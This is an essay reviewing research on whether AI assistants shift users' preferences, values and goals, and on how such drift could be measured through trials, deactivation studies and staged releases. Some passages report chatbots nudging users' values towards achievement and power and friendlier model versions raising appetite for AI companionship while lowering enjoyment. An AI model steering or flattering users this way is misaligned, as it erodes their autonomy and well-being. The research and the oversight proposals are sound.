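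Other choices, such as how much time to spend with people, build up over months. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 439 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters. Those who kept using it for companionship had less contact with other people and lower well-being. By the second survey, 108 had stopped using the app, and those who had used it most intensively at the start were the most likely to have continued. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to use the app, and people whose friendships were already fading may have had more reason to keep using it.

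### Values and goals

Rahman and colleagues tested directly whether an ordinary conversation changes what people value. They asked 200 Americans to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better job in another city or stay where their partner is happy. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of it. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values.

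All three models moved people towards personal interests and away from social ones, compared with the group that read the summary. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) and came mainly from values such as achievement and power. By the third dilemma, which participants handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The session typically took less than half an hour.

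Participants also reused words and ideas from their own conversation in the advice they wrote. Their advice resembled that conversation more than another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. The cause of the shift in values is less clear, because the summary only repeated points already in the dilemma, while the models could raise new ones, and the conversations took almost four minutes longer than reading.

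A shift this brief isn't preference drift, but it could still matter if someone makes a lasting decision before it fades. For example, a person who accepts the job during the conversation may still be living in another city long after their values have returned to normal.

Two trials lasted about a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to create versions that ranged from cold and formal to very friendly and eager for a relationship. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics.

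In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, people who had used the friendlier versions were about 6 points out of 100 more interested in having an AI companion in future. They also felt sadder when conversations ended, and their emotional and social health was no better. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one extra person came to want the AI more while liking it less.

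This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing preference drift. The change came from repeated use, since friendliness had no clear effect on interest in AI companions a month later among a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation. Participants probably didn't choose the change deliberately. But the change was a greater appetite for the product, and the researchers didn't follow participants beyond the month to see whether it lasted.

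*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-day trial conducted with OpenAI. The analysis covered 981 people who had agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose AI, a human or both for discussing personal issues.

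| Topic of conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Using ChatGPT every day wasn't enough to change people's preference for humans over AI. That preference weakened when the conversations could turn personal, although the fall in the "anything" group was too small to distinguish from chance. Even after a month of personal conversations, far more people would choose a human than an AI. The groups differed somewhat at the start, but the researchers adjusted for this. A bigger concern is that some of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out or missed too many sessions, and they may have liked the AI less than those who stayed.

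Some of this change may come from learning. In two shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues, people described an emotional experience to either an AI or a stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI over a stranger next time, against 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger. People who had originally wanted a human thought more highly of the AI's support afterwards. Someone who underestimated the AI and then found it helpful has a good reason to use it again. Learning less easily explains why Kirk and colleagues' participants wanted something more as they enjoyed it less.

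None of these studies shows a lasting change in what people aim for in life. The month-long trials measured interest in using AI, and relied mostly on what people said about themselves. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial of the companion app Replika in which researchers asked participants, four weeks after it ended, how much they wanted to connect with other people. Wanting to connect is closer to a life goal than interest in using AI is, but measuring it doesn't show whether someone has changed their mind about a career or having children. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that people's larger goals can change considerably over months, while most methods for evaluating language models assume that preferences stay fixed. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (2026),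 Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues predict gradual, unnoticed changes in users' thinking and behaviour, but offer this as a conjecture for others to test.

### Evidence from real conversations

AI companies hold records of how people use assistants outside experiments. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for patterns that could distort users' view of reality or weaken their judgement. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, a rate that would produce about 76,000 such conversations a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. About one in 300 involved a seriously vulnerable user. Software development made up around 40 per cent of use and carried very little risk. The study found fewer signs of actual harm than of potential harm.

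Even a share as small as one in 1,300 amounts to a large number of people. However, a conversation can show that a user relies heavily on the assistant without showing what they wanted a year ago or would have wanted without it.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied the values that Claude itself expresses. The researchers started with 700,000 conversations from a week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended on more than facts. Claude models then labelled the values in each reply. For example, if a user complained about a job that didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". The researchers found 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4 per cent of these conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9 per cent. Others depended on the subject, such as "healthy boundaries" in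 advice about relationships.

This shows which values users are exposed to, but not which ones they adopt. Someone can get help from a very professional assistant every day without becoming more professional. When Claude and a user express the same value, the user may have influenced Claude, because Claude often echoes values that users mention, such as authenticity. To protect privacy, the researchers counted only the values that users stated outright, so more than half of the conversations have no record of the user's values.

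A much smaller study, *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), asked users whether an AI had understood their values. Twenty people chatted with an AI for a month, then saw the picture of their values it had built from the conversations. By the end, 13 were convinced that AI can understand human values. The AI's picture matched participants' own questionnaire answers only moderately well, tending to overestimate how much they valued independence and underestimate how much they valued tradition. People who trust such a picture might start to live by it, as Lang fears, but Yun and colleagues didn't test whether anyone's values moved towards the AI's version.

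## How could a drift in people's preferences be detected?

A nurse has talked to an AI assistant most evenings for two years, and she now wants to leave the ward and start a business. She doesn't know whether the assistant influenced her. In those two years she also turned 40 and lost a colleague she loved working with, and she may sincerely remember wanting a business all along.

To find out whether this is preference drift, a researcher needs to know what the nurse wanted before she began using the assistant, and what she would probably want now without it. The researcher can know the first only if someone recorded it at the time. The second has to be estimated from similar people who don't use an assistant, and they are getting hard to find now that more than a billion people use AI. Those who remain may be unusual, and they also take advice from friends and relatives who use it. Lopez-Lopez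 and colleagues expect drift to spread through families and social circles in this way. If it does, the comparison group will drift too, and the assistant's effect will look smaller than it is.

Asking people what they want can also change the answer, since they may form a preference only when someone asks. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people's answers also depend on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or price them. If a researcher asks the nurse every month how much she would like to run a business, she may start to think about it.

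### Following the same people

In a panel study, researchers survey the same people before they start using an assistant and again at intervals. Unlike two separate polls, a panel can show that individuals changed their minds, but it can't show why. In the month-long ChatGPT trial by Shi and colleagues, the share of all participants who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent. By itself, that rise could reflect daily use, news about AI or the experience of being in a study. The researchers could narrow down the cause because they had assigned conversation topics at random, and people who discussed impersonal topics barely changed. Panels also lose participants, and the analysis of that trial left out almost half of the people who had completed its first survey.

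Without random assignment, researchers usually compare heavy users with light ones and adjust for differences such as age and income. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to distrust this comparison. It tried standard non-experimental methods on data from a large experiment, and the results were wrong in unpredictable directions, so researchers can't correct for the error by a known amount.

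*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by using household browsing records. It uses each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to estimate how much use the household would have for generative AI, and relates that estimate to later changes in browsing. The method works if old browsing habits are unrelated to other changes in people's lives after 2022, which may not always be true. For example, a household that often looked up homework answers in 2021 may have had a teenager who has since left home, which would also change its browsing.

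Long-running surveys and archives of text cover far more people than a panel, and they pick up any influence that users have on non-users. Researchers have traced the spread of "delve" through recorded speech, and they could track the ambitions people describe in job applications in the same way. But values also change for reasons that predate AI. Kanwal and Tran cite surveys that link differences between generations to the economic security people experienced early in life. And if applicants wrote their letters with ChatGPT, the archive may contain ambitions the model produced rather than their own. Such trends are therefore more useful for checking a prediction than for identifying the cause of a change. If a trial found that a popular assistant leads people to value achievement more, the same change should appear first in the groups that adopted the assistant first.

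### Taking the assistant away

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that paid people to stop using social media. Before the 2020 American election, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27 per cent of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the rest $25 to do so for one week. Since everyone had agreed to leave for at least a week, people in the two groups had less reason to drop out at different rates or to guess what the researchers hoped to find.

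The extra five weeks off Facebook or Instagram had almost no effect on political polarization or voter turnout, but reduced political participation, mainly online. They also improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, although the Instagram result was too uncertain to be conclusive after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a study of the 2022 French election, combined its own result with earlier ones and estimated that leaving Facebook improved well-being by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. If assistants change people's goals by similarly small amounts, only large studies will detect the change.

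Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, used the same design with 625 ChatGPT users in the United States. About half had to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including any sent from a phone. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met people in person more often. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues questions that they would otherwise have put to AI. The two-week group was still less lonely two weeks after regaining access to AI assistants.

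Loneliness isn't a goal, but researchers could add questions about goals to the same design. The new study would have the same weaknesses. In the two-week group, 86 per cent of people completed the final survey, against 74 per cent of the one-day group. Nearly a fifth of those two-week participants had used AI when they shouldn't have. Everyone who took part was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which someone whose job depends on it would probably refuse. The Facebook sample was also unusual, since Meta had to invite 10.6 million people to get it.

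Switching a ranking system off can also fail to reveal a change in preferences if the change lasts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 users of the social network X to either a chronological feed or one selected by X's algorithm for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithm moved the political opinions of people used to the chronological feed 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off.

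If the researchers had only switched the algorithm off, they might have concluded that it had no effect on opinions. In the same way, if an assistant had persuaded the nurse to start a business, she would still have the plan and the new contacts after she stopped using it. Comparing her with nurses who kept their assistants could show no difference, even though the assistants had changed them all. The asymmetry on X may partly reflect who was in each group, because only about a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed. Even so, a study of drift should randomize who starts using an assistant as well as who stops.

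Several weeks may also be too short to detect a drift. A summary of the X study by the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities. Career plans and ideas about a good life probably change slowly too.

Smaller studies can record what people miss when they go without AI. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) studied ten South Koreans who relied on language models as they went without them for four days. They could fill in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. Ten people are far too few to measure an average effect, but a diary records what someone wanted before they have had time to revise their account of it.

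### Giving it to some people first

An employer can give an assistant to some staff before others. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment in which Alibaba gave customer service agents access to an AI assistant that suggested replies. Some agents used it more than others, so the study estimated the effect of access separately from the effect of use. Suppose access changes a group's average ambition by 0.06 standard deviations, and 60 per cent of the group use the assistant because they have access. If access doesn't affect people who ignore the assistant, the effect on those who use it is 0.06 / 0.6, or 0.10 standard deviations.

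Companies create similar comparisons when they release a product in stages. The petition site Change.org gave its AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada 11 weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compared the change in petitions in those three countries with the change in Australia over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that influenced all four countries equally. Access to the tool added about 54 words to the typical petition, previously 110 words long, and made petitions more alike, but it didn't make them more likely to attract comments or signatures.

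Longer petitions don't show that anyone wanted something different. A study of goals would have to look at which causes people chose, ideally among people who had written petitions before the tool arrived. It would also need more than 11 weeks, but the comparison ended once Australians had the tool.

Facebook spread more slowly, opening to one American college after another in 2004 and 2005, and economists later used the timing to show that it had worsened students' mental health. But Facebook had no news feed then, as Allcott and colleagues point out, so its effects may be quite different now. AI changes at least as fast, so an assistant may be gone by the time researchers have measured a slow effect it caused.

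A company could still release one feature region by region. Memory across conversations would be a good choice, because an assistant that remembers its users can act on outdated information about them. If the company announced the order of release in advance, researchers could record people's goals in each region before the feature arrived.

Outages are random enough to serve as natural experiments, but they usually last only hours. They can show how people cope without an assistant, but probably not whether their goals have changed. Decisions with a deadline are the exception. If a popular assistant failed on the last day for choosing university courses, researchers could compare that day's choices with last-day choices in other years. Even a brief influence could matter, because students may live with the choice for years.

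### Comparing assistants with different defaults

Researchers could avoid the shortage of non-users by giving everyone an assistant and varying how it behaves. One version might suggest a goal when a user is vague, while another first asks the user to describe their goal. Participants wouldn't have to give up their assistant or know which version they have, so a study could run for a year.

Social media offers a precedent for this too. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment in which researchers cut the content that 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third during the 2020 campaign. They found no measurable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes.

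AI companies already run such comparisons for their own purposes. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week live test of two versions of a chatbot, each with about 6,700 users. More people came back to the new version at every point measured, though total time in conversation didn't change. They might have returned because the new version helped them more, or because it made them easier to please. A short survey of users' goals before and after the test would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

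Comparing two versions of an assistant can't reveal an influence that they share. Rahman and colleagues could detect the shift that all three of their chatbots caused only because another group had read a fixed summary. A long study of defaults therefore needs at least one group that uses something much plainer, such as a search engine.

### How many people would a study need?

Suppose researchers want to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. They want an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference if it is real (the study's power) and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

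n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many people.

A baseline survey can greatly reduce the number of people researchers need. If people's answers before and after correlate at 0.7, the first survey accounts for 0.7², or 49 per cent, of the variation in the second, so researchers need only 51 per cent as many people as they would without it. The correlation would probably fall over several years, and at 0.5 the baseline would reduce the number needed by only a quarter.

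If 30 per cent of the control group use the assistant when they are supposed to go without it, the difference between the groups shrinks from 0.1 to 0.07, and the study needs roughly twice as many participants to detect it.

| Conditions | People per group |
|---|---|
| No baseline, everyone follows instructions | 1,570 |
| Baseline correlated at 0.7 | 800 |
| No baseline, 30% of controls use the assistant | 3,200 |
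| Baseline and 30% of controls use it | 1,630 |
| The same, and a fifth of participants drop out | 2,040 |

Zhao and colleagues planned their study to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the size of the one they found. Surveying people several times made their estimates more precise, but with about 310 people in each group, an effect of 0.10 is still near the limit of what the study could detect. Studies near that limit tend to overestimate the effects they find, so someone should repeat this one with a larger sample. A longer study would be expensive, since keeping 1,570 people off AI for a year at $40 each per week would cost about $3.3 million.

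A company's test with 6,700 users per version could detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations if every user answered a survey, or about 0.15 if one in ten did.

Changes in rare decisions take much larger samples to detect. In the earlier example, a model led one in 200 of its users, or half a million people, to choose a different career. If they all chose the same profession, the share of users entering it might rise from 10 to 10.5 per cent, and a study would need about 58,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. An experiment with 1,570 people per group could easily miss a change that small.

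### What should researchers measure?

The best way to start is to have people write down their goals in their own words before they use the assistant, and then lock those statements away. The nurse could describe what she hopes to be doing in five years and what she would refuse to give up for it. If she later wanted to start a business and wrongly remembered that she had always wanted one, researchers could check her memory against what she wrote.

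People can list many goals without saying which matters most, so researchers also need to make them choose. For example, they could offer a nurse a management course or extra days off worth the same amount, and give some participants whichever they picked. Each survey should ask in the same way and use more than one kind of question.

Records of time and money show what people do, but an assistant can change that without changing what they want. The person who divides 100 hours equally between writing and the piano moves to about 67 hours of writing when an assistant doubles their writing output. In a removal test, they would go without the assistant for a few weeks. If they returned to 50 hours of each, their goals had probably stayed the same. If they settled at 60 hours of writing and 40 of piano, the formula from that example implies that they now give writing about 22 per cent more weight,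 although they might also be writing more because they have a novel to finish.

Survey answers can hide a change in preferences if people start using the scale differently. Suppose the nurse rates the importance of getting ahead at 6 out of 10. After a year of discussing successful founders with her assistant, she works on her business plan every weekend but still answers 6, because her idea of a 10 has risen. Researchers can check for this by also asking her to rate how important getting ahead is to an imaginary person, such as Amira, who works late twice a week in the hope of promotion. If the nurse first gave Amira an 8 and now gives her a 6, she has moved from rating herself two points below Amira to rating herself the same. The check works only if she understands Amira's situation the same way both times.

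### Would people endorse the change?

None of these measures shows whether people welcome the change. To find out, researchers could have the nurse reread her original statement, explain what the study found about the assistant's influence, and ask whether she is glad she changed.

They would have to be careful about what they told the nurse, because experiments measure average effects and can't show what caused one person's decision. Suppose 30 per cent of nurses with one version of an assistant decide to leave nursing, against 20 per cent with another. If the first version didn't persuade anyone to stay, about one in three of its leavers would have stayed with the other version. Nobody can tell which ones, so the nurse could learn only that there was roughly a one in three chance that she would have stayed if she had used the other version.

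The wording of the explanation can also affect people's answers. They may resent a change if they are told that an assistant "steered" them, but welcome it if they are told that it "helped them discover" something. Researchers could try several wordings, and also ask some participants what they think of the change before telling them its cause. If 80 per cent were glad of the change before they were told and only 50 per cent afterwards, many people's approval had depended on not knowing the cause.

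They should also question the nurses who stayed. If both groups are equally happy with how things turned out, their endorsement can't show which version is better, as with Mary and her health plans. Offering the nurses who left help to go back, such as paid retraining for the ward, would test whether they regret leaving enough to return.

### Can an AI system do the measuring?

Reading thousands of written goals is slow, so researchers will be tempted to use a language model instead. Shi and colleagues used one to classify the conversations in their trial and had people check the classifications. That check is important because the model may have the same tendencies as the assistant under study.

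The AI that Yun and colleagues tested overestimated how much people valued independence, and participants objected that it gave too much weight to things they had mentioned in passing. An error that affects everyone equally would cancel out in a comparison between groups. But suppose the AI scores independence 0.2 standard deviations too high whenever an assistant has polished the text. If 60 per cent of the people with an assistant submit polished text and only 10 per cent of the others do, the groups' scores will differ by 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.1 standard deviations, even if nobody's values have changed. The study was designed to find an effect of exactly this size.

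Researchers could reduce this risk by collecting goals in speech or handwriting and by having people who don't know which group each participant is in score a random sample. They should also use the same version of the model throughout, since the effects of an update could be mistaken for a change in the participants. An AI interviewer would be riskier still, because its questions could supply the words researchers are trying to trace.

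### An institutional version

Institutions leave more records than people do. Suppose a company owns 40 local newspapers and gives half of them an AI system that recommends which stories to pursue, then gives it to the rest two years later. Researchers could collect budgets, promotion criteria and mission statements from several years before the change, then track them at all 40 newspapers. If spending on investigations fell from 12 to 8 per cent of the budget at the early adopters and from 12 to 10 per cent at the others, the system would account for about two points of the four-point fall. But with so few newspapers, a couple of unusual ones could produce that result.

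An organization can change its spending without changing its purpose. Chin and colleagues distinguish higher-level goals from the lower-level ones that serve them. A newspaper that moves money from page design to data analysis may be pursuing the same purpose in a new way. It would be more revealing if the newspaper began promoting reporters for following the system's recommendations even when a story had no commercial value. Mission statements need the most cautious reading, because AI may have drafted the new ones.

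To learn what the documents leave out, researchers could ask editors every year to rank a similar set of story proposals, including the care-home investigation, as if money and traffic didn't matter. If editors who had been there from the start began to rank the investigation lower, that would suggest internalization. If only the new editors ranked it low, selection would be the more likely explanation. Researchers would need to collect the first rankings before the system is introduced.

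### Who holds the data?

Developers have records of how people use assistants, but they rarely know what those people wanted beforehand. Outside researchers can ask people what they want, but often can't see how they use assistants. Two weeks after the experiment by Zhao and colleagues ended, people who had given up AI for 14 days said they were using it less than the other participants did, but the usage records that 326 participants agreed to share showed no clear difference. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's help, which kept the company out of their decisions, but only 599 participants recorded their feeds at the end.

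The Facebook experiments show that a company can cooperate with outside researchers without controlling the findings. Academics worked unpaid alongside Meta's researchers and had the final say on the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. They also registered their plan before the data were available. But Meta had to agree to the project, and a company can avoid an embarrassing result by refusing to allow a study.

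Privacy is harder to protect here than in a study of clicks, because a file linking someone's private ambitions to their conversations would be valuable to an employer or an advertiser. An independent institute could keep the written goals, while the developer sent it only a code for each consenting participant, the version of the assistant they used and how often they used it. The conversations could then stay with the developer, although researchers would learn less about how any change happened. A company could also misuse the findings by deliberately choosing the default that changes people's goals most.

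Developers could publish a good deal without revealing anyone's conversations. For each large test, including those that found nothing, they could report how the versions differed, how long the test ran and which outcomes they measured. They could survey a small random sample of consenting users about their goals before a major release and again a year later, and publish the totals. They could also keep old versions available so that researchers who find a change in people's preferences after two years can still test the assistant that may have caused it.
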